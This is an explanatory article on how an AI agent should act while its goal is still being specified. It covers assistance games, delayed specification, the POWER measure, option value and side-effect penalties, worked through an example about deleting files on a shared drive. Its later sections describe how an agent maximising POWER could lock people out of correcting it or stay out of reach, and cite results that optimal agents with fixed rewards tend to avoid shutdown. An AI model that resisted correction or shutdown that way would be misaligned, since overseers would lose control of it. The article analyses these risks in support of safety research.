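# Progressive goal specification: how an AI agent should act when its objective will be clarified later

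## What does it mean to specify an AI system's goal in stages?

People seldom state their whole goal when they assign a task. An AI agent, a system that acts on someone's behalf, often starts with a short instruction and learns the rest from answers to its questions, complaints about its work, and new instructions. Progressive goal specification is the problem of how such an agent should act while it is still learning the goal. The phrase is only a descriptive label. Decision theorists, roboticists, economists and software engineers have each worked on parts of the problem, mostly under other names, and no established theory unites their work.

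The *principal* is the person or organization the agent acts for. A person giving instructions to a product can also be called the "user". The *objective* is what the principal wants. Researchers write it as a parameter θ (the Greek letter theta), which determines how good each outcome is. An instruction is *underspecified* when it is compatible with several objectives that call for different actions.

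### One instruction, two objectives

A user tells an agent to "clear out the old experiment files" on a drive that a research group shares. The request is consistent with two objectives. Under θ1, the user mainly wants to free up space, and all the old files may be deleted. Under θ2, the group needs the raw data for a paper and would rather the files stay where they are until the paper is finished. Based on what it has seen of the user and the drive, the agent assigns a probability of 0.75 to θ1 and 0.25 to θ2. It has four options.

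| Action | Payoff under θ1 | Payoff under θ2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all the old files | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Archive them | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Keep them | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Delete only the temporary files | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The payoffs are hypothetical. Archiving has a low payoff under θ2 because the paper's authors would have to fetch the data back, and deleting the temporary files has a low payoff because the analysis still reads some of them. Weighting each payoff by the probability of its objective gives the last column. An agent that considers only expected payoff and expects to learn nothing more will delete everything, and one time in four this will destroy data the group needs. That deletion is an *irreversible action*, meaning that nobody can undo its effects or compensate for them with acceptable effort or expense, but the calculation counts the loss like any other negative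 payoff.

The best choice also depends on the probabilities. Deleting everything has the highest expected payoff only when the probability of θ1 exceeds 0.6875. Between 0.5 and 0.6875, the agent should delete only the temporary files, and below 0.5 it should keep everything. Archiving never has the highest expected payoff, though its worst-case payoff (2) is better than that of any other action.

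### Unstated, unformed and changed goals

The user could have said nothing about raw data for quite different reasons. Perhaps the user knows about the paper and did not mention it. The goal is then *unstated*, and the user could settle the matter with a one-sentence *clarification*, which is information about the objective that does not change the objective.

Perhaps the user has never considered whether the paper needs the raw data. The part of the goal that matters is then *unformed*. If the agent asked whether it could delete everything, the user might say yes and regret it a week later. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modelled a related case, in which a robot helps a person who learns the reward function only by receiving rewards.

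The goal can also change. Suppose that on Monday the user really does want every file deleted, but on Tuesday a journal editor asks for the raw data. The user's new instruction is a *revision*, a change made while work is under way, rather than a *correction*, which is the principal's response to something the agent has already done wrong. An agent that deleted the files on Monday understood Monday's objective correctly. Asking questions about that objective would not have saved the data, but archiving the files would have.

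A user can also know the goal but not what it takes to reach it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so a plain retry charges customers twice. The owner surely wants one charge per order but would not think to say so, and a question about preferences might never bring up this requirement, which the agent can find in the logs.

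Logs of coding work preserve the whole exchange, so they can be used to measure how often first instructions leave out something that matters. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Liu and colleagues drew 100 of these at random, with an average of 17 user turns each. In 56% of them, human annotators judged that the first instruction left out at least one requirement that later proved necessary. Of the substantive requirements that users added later in those sessions, the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% from the project and the work so far.

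With 100 sessions, sampling error alone means the 56% could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. For the 52%, the annotators counted any evidence that had appeared by the time the user spoke, including results and error messages from the agent's own attempts, so an agent could not necessarily have guessed half of the missing requirements at the outset. The annotators had also seen the user's later message, and a requirement tends to look easier to infer once someone has stated it. The developers in the dataset had all chosen to log their sessions publicly, which makes them early adopters. Code projects are also unusually rich in evidence, and a shared drive may hold far less.

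The same logs give a rough idea of how often goals change. Baumann and colleagues used language models to sort sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who corrects the agent's output in detail but keeps the same goal. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway, accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code and 8.0% of the others. "Vague requesters" leave the task underspecified and let the agent decide. Transcripts do not show whether these users had a definite goal and were being brief or had not thought it through, so it is unknown how common each case is.

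### The formal vocabulary

Most formal work on the problem builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model of making decisions step by step. A *state* is everything about the world that is relevant to the choice. In this example, it includes which files exist, where they are and who has opened them recently. An *action* moves the world from one state to another, sometimes with some randomness. The agent can restore the files from the state that follows archiving, but not from the state that follows deleting. The *reward* is a number assigned to each step, and the payoffs in the table are rewards that depend on both θ and the action.

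*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.9 per day and everything on the drive may be deleted, clearing it in two days is worth 8.1 instead of 10, so waiting for an answer lowers the value of the reward. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent can meet.

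An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows the reward function. The agent at the shared drive doesn't, so it has a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible θ. It updates this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each objective by the probability of seeing the evidence if that objective were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the agent finds a manuscript draft in a neighbouring folder, last edited a week ago, and such a draft would turn up with probability 0.3 under θ1 and 0.6 under θ2. The products are 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4. Deleting everything now has an expected payoff of 2, against 3.4 for deleting only the temporary files, so finding the draft has changed what the agent should do without any new input from the user.

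Shah's doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, uses evidence of this sort. People have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so its condition already reflects what they want. Shah found the method particularly good at identifying things that should stay as they are, which people are also likely to forget to mention. But an agent that only optimises the reward it infers from the state of the drive will strongly prefer the drive as it stands, and will never clear anything out. So the agent has to combine the evidence from the folders with the evidence from the instruction.

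When part of the state is hidden from the agent, the model becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. An uncertain goal fits this model if we treat θ as a hidden part of the state. The agent can see the drive's contents but not the objective, so its policy maps beliefs to actions. Reading a project's notes before changing its files earns no reward in itself, but it can be the best first action because it improves later choices. POMDPs are in general far harder to solve computationally than ordinary Markov decision processes.

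### Assistance games

A POMDP has one decision-maker. In 2014, Fern and colleagues modelled assistance as a POMDP in which the human is part of the environment and the goal is an unobserved part of the state. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games, but most later work starts from the two-player version.

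An *assistance game* is a game in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the game consists of a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, a rule T for how states follow one another, a set Θ of possible objectives with a reward function R, a starting distribution P₀ over states and objectives, and a discount factor γ. Play goes as follows:

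1. Chance draws a starting state and an objective θ from P₀. The human sees θ. The agent sees only the state, but knows P₀.
2. Both players observe the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ the agent's, and each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and the players go back to step 2.

In the shared drive example, P₀ contains the 0.75 and the 0.25. The user's actions include typing, answering and moving files; the agent's include the four in the table and asking a question. Since both players gain from the same outcome, the user has a reason to explain and the agent has a reason to find out, without an explicit reward for either. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) saw something similar in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* when they trained an agent alongside a partner who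 knew the task. The pair developed information-seeking and question-answering by themselves.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, which allowed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to prove that every such game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker and |S| × |Θ| hidden states. If the drive can be in a thousand configurations and there are two objectives, the equivalent problem has two thousand hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief about θ, so the agent doesn't need to store the conversation once it has updated that belief.

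The theorem describes the best that the human and the agent could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ, but real users make no such agreement. This also affects the agent's belief about θ because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what an action reveals depends on the human's entire policy. "Clear out the old files" is weak evidence for θ1 if the user always writes tersely, but stronger evidence if the user normally lists exceptions. The agent therefore needs a *user model*, an assumption about what a principal with a given objective would say or do, and the accuracy of its belief depends on that assumption.

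Researchers have since varied the basic game. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies *delayed specification*, the special case in which the agent learns the full objective at some later, uncertain time. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), each player sees only part of the world. This is closer to the shared drive, where the agent has read folders that the user has not opened in years. The convenient reduction does not carry over to this general case, and finding optimal policies becomes intractable in the worst case. Still, *AssistanceZero* applies the framework to a Minecraft building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient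 learning algorithms for a version in which the players meet repeatedly.

### Learning the goal first, or learning it while acting

An older plan is to learn the reward function first and then optimise it. The classic tool for the learning step is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what reward would explain a person's observed behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is at least roughly optimal.

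Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assuming a person's demonstration is expert behaviour can lead to a worse result, even when the person is an expert. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ (between 0 and 1), and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples and, acting alone, would do best to make two of them, worth 1.02. A robot that began with all values of θ equally likely and assumed expert behaviour would conclude only that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human had made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have inferred indifference and made 50 of each, worth 50. The human would give up 0.02 in the demonstration and gain about 4 afterwards. A person who understands the robot will therefore choose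 items that teach it, so an algorithm that expects the person to act as they would alone has the wrong user model.

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, criticized the split between learning and acting. They showed that reward learning is an assistance game with two restrictions: the human only communicates, and the agent finishes learning before it acts. Lifting these restrictions lets the agent do things that a two-stage system cannot. In their example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy and cannot yet say which filling to use. Every pie needs a crust, so the robot makes the dough and asks about the filling later. A system that must finish learning before it acts would have to wait or guess.

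In the shared drive example, the corresponding agent starts by listing the old files, because it needs the list under either objective and making it destroys nothing. It can also be more selective about its questions. A reward learner that tries to estimate the user's preferences accurately might ask which of last year's experiments mattered most. An agent that learns in order to act would instead ask whether anyone still needs the raw data, because the answer determines whether to delete or keep it.

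The split does have advantages. Someone can inspect a learned reward before any agent acts on it, and each half of the system is simpler to build. An agent that plans over everything it might learn later needs much more computation. Learning while acting also doesn't help an agent whose list of objectives leaves out what the user wants. If the user wants the files moved to a colleague's drive, and Θ contains only θ1 and θ2, more evidence will only make the agent more confident in one of two wrong answers.

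### Contracts and goal reasoning

Economists and lawyers dealt with incomplete specifications long before AI researchers did. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance, and nobody writes one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) reviews the reasons and identifies a counterpart in AI for most of them. People cannot foresee every contingency, drafting takes effort, and some conditions are impossible to describe or verify. Parties also sometimes leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. The counterpart in AI is planned iteration on a system's reward. A user can therefore have good reason to leave a gap in the first instruction.

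Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The user of the shared drive relies on a similar implied term, that clearing out the drive does not include deleting data a colleague is about to publish. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write such terms into an agent one by one, or replace them with a blanket rule to disturb as little as possible. The boxes might hold urgently needed medical equipment, and then nobody would care about the vase. Likewise, if the drive is full and tonight's experiment will fail for lack of space, keeping every file does harm.

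The analogy is weaker when it comes to interests, because a human contractor has their own and may demand payment to accept new terms, whereas the agent in an assistance game shares the human's reward by definition. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a real system optimises the reward its designers stated, so the conflict of interest returns when that reward differs from what the designers meant.

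Research on *goal reasoning* approached this problem from planning and robotics. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, describes agents that deliberate about their own goals and may change them, and identifies two conditions that make this worthwhile: the operator is not always available, and nobody can say in advance which goal suits every situation. Unmanned underwater vehicles, which can be out of contact for weeks, meet both. One model in this tradition is almost literally goal specification in stages. It pairs each goal with a set of constraints and adds more constraints as the agent moves from formulating the goal to carrying it out. For example, "clear out the old files" would become "clear out the old files, except the raw data", and later perhaps "and not before the paper is accepted". But an agent of the kind Aha describes may also replace the goal it was given when events seem to warrant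 it, whereas in an assistance game θ remains the human's throughout and new evidence changes only the agent's estimate of it.

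## What should the agent do before it learns the full goal?

In the simplest model of the waiting period, the agent cannot ask questions or learn by watching. It acts on its initial beliefs until, at some point, the user explains the whole goal. Turner and colleagues, who introduced this delayed specification game, give the example of an empty restaurant. The staff know roughly what customers tend to order, so they can start getting ready before anyone arrives.

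### The delayed specification game

The game has the same ingredients as a general assistance game. It begins in a fixed state s₀, and a probability distribution D over Θ, the set of possible objectives, describes what the agent believes at the start. Turner and colleagues then add four restrictions:

- The reward R(s, θ) depends only on the current state and the objective.
- The human's actions do not change the world. At each step the human either says nothing or states the complete reward function.
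- The human speaks at a random time t, and neither the state nor anything the agent does affects when that is.
- Before t, the agent has no way of learning about θ.

Play therefore has two phases. Once the human has spoken, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with a known goal. The human only ever states the true reward function, so the agent can do no better than switch to an optimal policy for it. In principle, this leaves only the question of the *prefix policy*, which is how the agent behaves before the human speaks.

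### Reward now against ability later

Suppose the human speaks at step t. Until then the agent collects the reward of each state it passes through. From step t onwards it can collect V*(sₜ, θ), the highest discounted total that an agent who knows θ can get from state sₜ. The whole run is worth

R(s₀, θ) + γR(s₁, θ) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁, θ) + γᵗV*(sₜ, θ).

The agent does not know θ before step t, so its path up to that point cannot depend on θ. This means we can average each term over the possible objectives separately. Write R̄(s) for the average reward of a state and V*(s) for the average of V*(s, θ). The expected value of a prefix policy is then

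E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV*(sₜ)],

where E averages over the time t and over any randomness in the path. Before the answer, the agent earns only what its states are worth on average. When the answer arrives, what counts is how well the agent can serve each objective from where it stands. V*(s) is an average of best results, one for each objective, and this is never lower than the best result for the average objective, because the agent makes its later choices after learning θ.

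Turner and colleagues express this trade-off with a quantity called POWER. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, had defined it to study whether optimal agents tend to gain control over their environments. It is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × (V*(s) − R̄(s)).

Subtracting R̄(s) removes the reward for the current step, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into a per-step average and keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent could earn from the next step onwards if someone told it the goal now. Solving this definition for V*(s), substituting it into the expected value and multiplying by 1 − γ gives the paper's central theorem, that the agent should choose the prefix policy that maximises

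(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹POWER(sₜ)].

If every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters. The same is true when γ is 1, because the reward from any finite wait is negligible compared with the reward from an endless future. If every state has the same POWER, the agent should maximise average reward, R̄. It should also do this as the expected wait grows without limit, because the POWER term vanishes.

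### A fixed chance of an answer at each step

The general formula still leaves the agent comparing whole paths. It becomes much easier to use if the human speaks with the same probability p at every step. Let W(s) be the value of arriving in state s uninformed, just before the agent finds out whether the human will speak at this step. With probability p the human speaks, and the agent's future is worth V*(s) on average. With probability 1 − p the agent earns R̄(s) and moves to another state s′, still uninformed. So

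W(s) = pV*(s) + (1 − p)(R̄(s) + γ max E[W(s′)]),

where the maximum is over the agent's actions. If we define R′(s) = (1 − p)R̄(s) + pV*(s), this becomes

W(s) = R′(s) + (1 − p)γ max E[W(s′)].

This is the standard equation for a Markov decision process with reward R′ and discount factor (1 − p)γ. Turner and colleagues prove the same result by rearranging an infinite sum. The discount factor is lower than γ because the uninformed phase ends with probability p at each step, and R′ already includes everything the agent earns after that.

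The gain is large because planning with a hidden goal is normally very hard. Standard algorithms solve ordinary Markov decision processes in polynomial time (the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete, which makes a polynomial-time method even less likely than for NP-complete problems. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot run an optimal policy efficiently even after unlimited preparation. The difficulty comes from the agent's belief, which can change with every observation, so a plan has to cover every belief the agent might hold. In the delayed game, the belief stays at D until the human speaks and then becomes certain, so the agent doesn't have to track a changing belief. With a constant p it doesn't need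 a clock either, because the expected remaining wait is always the same.

The agent still needs V*, so it must solve one decision process for each possible objective and then a final one with reward R′. In the shared drive example, that makes three small problems. With the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero*, an agent would have to estimate V* from a sample.

### How long should the agent wait before deleting?

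The earlier table gave each action a single payoff. Suppose instead that one tenth of the payoff accrues at each step and that γ is 0.9. Staying in the same state forever is then worth the original payoff, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The old files start on the drive. The agent can archive, restore or delete them, each in one step, and deletion is permanent. To keep the example small, we omit the option of deleting only the temporary files.

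If the files are in the archive when the user speaks, the agent earns 0.2 for that step. Under θ1 it then deletes the files, for 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Under θ2 it then restores them, for 0.2 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. Weighting these by 0.75 and 0.25 gives V* = 8.3. If the agent has already deleted the files, what the user says makes no difference, and V* is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

| State of the files | Average reward per step, R̄ | POWER | Average attainable value, V* |
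|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Archived | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.3 |
| Kept in place | 0.15 | 0.9 | 8.25 |

Archiving the files and keeping them in place give the same POWER, because the agent can reach every state in one step from either. No state could have more. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that POWER never exceeds the reward of the best state for each objective, averaged over objectives. Here that average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9.

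On each step without an answer, archiving the files earns the agent 0.3 less than deleting them. When the answer comes, having archived them leaves it 3.3 better off. Archiving therefore has the higher R′ when 3.3p > 0.3(1 − p), or p > 1/12. With a constant p, the average wait is 1/p, so the agent should archive the files if it expects to wait less than 12 steps and delete them if it expects to wait longer. Keeping them in place always gives an R′ 0.05 lower than archiving them.

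The totals confirm this. Counting from the next step, deletion is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 whatever p is. At p = 0.2, archiving has an R′ of 1.82 and a discount factor of 0.72, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.82 / (1 − 0.72) = 5.85, more than deletion. At p = 0.05, archiving is worth only about 3.76, less than deletion.

The comparison weights attainable value later against average reward now by the odds p/(1 − p). *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) derives the same odds as the proper weight for a penalty on side effects. This weight goes to 0 as p approaches 0, so an agent that expects to wait a very long time has little reason to keep its options open. The dissertation mistakenly states that the weight goes to infinity.

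The 12-step limit also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 it rises to 132 steps, because the agent has much more future reward at stake and loses no more per step by waiting.

An answer that takes 12 steps on average is also worth more than one certain to arrive at step 12. If the user will certainly speak at step n, archiving is worth 1.8 + 6.3 × 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds 4.5 only if n is 8 or less. When the timing is random, discounting means that an early answer adds more value than an equally late one removes. Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a constant p when the agent knows only the average wait, because this adds the least information beyond that average. An agent that knows when the user's meeting ends should use that time instead.

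### Evidence from robots that plan for unknown tasks

In *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments*, Talukder, Arnob and Stein (2024) measured the value of a similar trade-off by simulating a robot that receives tasks one after another and can usually finish each in several ways. The robot looks for the way that minimizes the effort of the current task plus the expected effort of one unknown further task. Asked to bring water to a desk, it may wash and fill a jar instead of using a cup, because someone might ask for a clean jar next. Calculating the expected effort exactly takes too long, so the robot estimates it with a neural network.

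Compared with a planner that ignored later tasks, this robot reduced the average cost per task by 5.4% in simulated homes and by 31.5% in a simulated restaurant. The home tasks only involved moving objects, while the restaurant tasks also included serving and cleaning, which may explain why looking ahead helped more there.

Talukder and colleagues also let the robot rearrange the rooms before it received any task. The robot then minimizes only the expected future cost, much as only POWER matters when all states have the same average reward. Preparation and anticipatory planning together reduced costs by 40.6% in the homes and 42.5% in the restaurant. In the homes, nearly all of the reduction came from preparation, since the short-sighted planner did almost as well in a prepared home.

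These robots faced a series of separate tasks, whereas the user of the shared drive has one goal to clarify. The robots also had the true task probabilities when they learned to estimate costs. The savings therefore show how much looking ahead can help an agent with the right prior.

### If the answer leaves some doubt

In the delayed game, the human states the complete reward function in one message, but real answers are often vague or partly wrong. Suppose the user's answer about the raw data is right with probability 0.8 under either objective, and no second answer will follow. After "you can delete it", the agent's probability for θ1 rises to 0.92, and it deletes the files. After "we need it", the probability falls to 0.43, and the agent restores them. The average attainable value from the archive falls from 8.3 to 6.23, so archiving beats deletion only if the agent expects the answer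 within about five steps.

Option value shrinks as the answer becomes less reliable, but it disappears only when no possible answer would change what the agent does. The two phases are also no longer cleanly separated, because after a partial answer the agent is still uncertain and, if it expects to hear more, still has reason to avoid irreversible actions.

Some practical assistants make the opposite simplification and plan as if all doubt will end after the current step. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and ambiguous requests, such as a request for "the red key" when there are several. At each step, it picks the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across the plans the person may have in mind. This standard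 approximation, known as QMDP, is equivalent to setting p to 1 and planning again at every step.

For the shared drive, QMDP would always archive the files, because 8.3 is more than 5. With p = 0.05, this loses about 0.74 compared with deletion, and the agent would keep waiting even if no answer ever came. QMDP also never takes an action only to gain information, since it assumes it is about to receive that information anyway. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls the approximation optimistic in general, but proves it exact for a class of games in which a single human action identifies the goal.

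### If the agent can affect the timing

The game also assumes that the agent's actions don't affect when the human speaks. If the human instead speaks with probability p(s) in state s, the equation for W(s) still holds with p(s) in place of p. The agent still solves an ordinary decision process, but its discount factor now varies from state to state.

The agent's incentives do change. If it could raise p from 0.05 to 0.2, it would increase the value of its best prefix policy from 4.5 to 5.85, so it would give up as much as 1.35 in value to hear from the user sooner.

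The agent also has reason to stay where an answer can reach it. Suppose p is 0.2 while the agent is connected to the network, but archiving the files would disconnect both the drive and the agent. An agent using the fixed-p formula would value archiving at 5.85, even though no answer could reach it after it disconnected. An agent using p(s) would leave the files where they are, which is worth about 5.69.

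POWER measures what the agent could achieve if it knew the goal, but not whether anyone can still tell it the goal. Turner and colleagues warn about this gap in their own result. An agent that maximises its POWER in an environment it shares with people may prevent them from correcting it, and an agent that wanders too far may be hard to reach. Locking other users out of the drive might even increase POWER, since nobody else could then move the files.

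Within the game, an agent that accounted for the effect on p would gain nothing by blocking the message, because it expects to learn from the message exactly what it should maximise. By contrast, Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that when an agent already has a fixed reward and can be shut down, in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open. The argument for preserving options is therefore safe only for an agent that treats the human's message as authoritative.

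POWER also leaves out everyone else's options, which can be worth preserving too. *Courteous Anticipation* (2026) compared robots that planned only for their own future tasks with robots that also considered how they would leave things for the others. Considering the others lowered total cost by 4.5% in a home with two robots and by 6.7% in a restaurant with three.

A related assumption is that the objective does not respond to the agent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make a similar assumption in their repeated game, where the human's preferences may change from round to round but the sequence must be fixed before play begins. They prove fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance when preferences can adapt to what has happened.

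### If the agent learns something earlier

In the delayed game, silence carries no information, because the human is equally likely to speak under every objective. Real users probably object sooner when something they need is at risk. Suppose a user who needs the raw data speaks with probability 0.3 at each step, and a user who doesn't need it speaks with probability 0.1. Each silent step multiplies the odds of θ1 by 0.9/0.7. Over four silent steps, the agent's probability for θ1 rises from 0.75 to 0.79, 0.83, 0.86 and finally 0.89.

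Waiting one more step before deleting loses 0.8 under θ1, because the files could already be gone, but gains 5.52 on average under θ2, because the user may still object. The agent should therefore wait as long as its probability for θ1 is below about 0.87. This makes the best plan to archive the files and delete them after four silent steps. The optimal action depends on how long the user has been silent, so no fixed rule that maps states to actions is optimal. The plan also relies heavily on the user model. If the user is on holiday, their silence isn't evidence for θ1, and the agent may delete data that the group needs.

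The calculation is even harder when the agent watches what the user does. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that finding the best policy for an assistant that watches the user is PSPACE-complete, even when the effects of every action are certain. The proof uses a contrived case in which the user's behaviour reveals almost nothing until it is too late, so everyday problems may be much easier.

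For a narrower class of problems, Fern and colleagues showed that even a short-sighted assistant does well. Compared with an assistant that knows the goal, it loses no more than the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the goal was at the start. This class only includes problems in which unhelpful actions do no harm, so it excludes those in which the assistant could delete data that someone needs.

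The argument for reversible actions still holds. Information that arrives early can raise but not lower the value of a state in which the agent can still act on it, and it adds nothing once the files are gone.

### If the prior is wrong

All these results also assume that D is right. Suppose one user in four needs the raw data, but the agent estimates one in ten. It will archive the files only if it expects an answer within 2.4 steps. With p = 0.2, it deletes them and gives up the 1.35 that archiving would have gained. The draft manuscript from the earlier example has the opposite effect. It lowers the probability of θ1 to 0.6, which makes keeping the files in place the best choice however long the answer takes.

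In the delayed game, a wrong prior does limited damage because the human's message replaces it completely. The agent loses some reward while it waits, plus anything it destroys in that time. When people can communicate only through their actions, the damage may not be limited in this way. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants one of two shapes. The robot assumes that the human acts as if building alone. A sensible first move towards the shape the human wants can also be a sensible first move towards the other, so it is weak evidence. If the robot starts with a probability above two thirds on the wrong shape, it will finish that shape whichever sensible move the human makes.

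A prior can also leave out the true objective, as in the earlier example of the user who wants the files moved to a colleague's drive. An agent that archived the files can still move them when told to, but this is partly luck, since it depends on the unlisted goal needing the same things as the listed ones. The usefulness of POWER also depends on the distribution used to calculate it. Turner, Smith and colleagues point out that if the distribution rewards only a dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

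Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D, like the objective, is hard to specify in practice. They see existing side-effect penalties as a way to find prefix policies that are reasonably insensitive to D, but they did not prove when such penalties solve the delayed game.

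## How can an agent measure and keep its options open?

The calculations so far used a short list of possible objectives with a probability for each. An agent without such a list needs another way to tell which actions close off choices that someone may want later. Economists had already worked out the value of keeping such choices open.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered land that a planner can develop now, develop later or leave wild. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn more about the benefits before the second decision. They proved that a planner who ignores the coming information undervalues preservation, even if indifferent to risk. Economists call the difference quasi-option value. Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that a planner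 who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages chooses the irreversible action too often.

A two-day version of the shared drive example shows the effect. Each payoff is split evenly between the two days, there is no discounting, and the user states the objective overnight. Deleting everything on the first day is worth 2.5 a day on average, or 5 in total. Archiving is worth 1 on the first day. On the second day, the agent knows the objective and can delete the files under θ1, for 5, or restore them under θ2, for 3, which averages 4.5. Archiving is therefore worth 5.5 in total, more than deleting. An agent that planned the second day using only its first-day beliefs would expect to delete the archived files for 2.5, so it would value archiving at 3.5 and prefer to delete everything at once. The quasi-option value is the difference between 5.5 and 3.5, which is 2.

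### When irreversibility is no reason to wait

In this example, archiving is better than deleting by only 0.5. The agent should delete the files at once if a full drive would make tonight's experiment fail and reduce the value by more than 0.5, or if the probability of θ1 is above 0.78. Quasi-option value is zero if the agent will learn nothing new or if nothing it could learn would change its choice.

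The model doesn't cover two further cases. First, waiting can be irreversible, as when a deadline passes, and then both acting and waiting close off options. Second, the model assumes that the planner will receive information regardless of what it does. If the agent can learn only by acting, for instance by deleting one old folder and seeing whether anyone complains, a small irreversible step may be worth more than waiting.

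Arrow, Fisher and Henry take the possible benefits as given. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started instead from how a person ranks menus, meaning sets of outcomes from which the person will choose later. Archiving offers a menu of three outcomes (deleted, archived, restored), and deletion a menu of one. Kreps assumed a complete and consistent ranking with two properties. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. And if adding certain items to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a larger menu is worth nothing either. He proved that a person with such a ranking chooses as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

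U(best item for taste 1) + U(best item for taste 2) + …

The average attainable value V* from the delayed specification game has this form, with objectives in place of tastes. The first property excludes people who would rather avoid temptation or who find a long menu tiring. More importantly for an agent's designer, the theorem guarantees that a list of tastes exists for anyone who meets its conditions, but it does not supply the list. Each measure below supplies a different one.

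### Three measures

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the states of the world as the list. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. *Relative reachability* compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

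d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent then maximises its task reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

With the files in place as the baseline and γ at 0.9, archiving them makes one state slightly harder to reach, so d is 0.1/3, or 0.03. Deleting them makes two states unreachable, so d is 1.9/3, or 0.63. If the task reward is the average reward per step from before (0.5 for deleted, 0.2 for archived, 0.15 for in place), the agent deletes the files when β is below 0.5, archives them when β is between 0.5 and 1.5, and leaves them in place when β is above 1.5.

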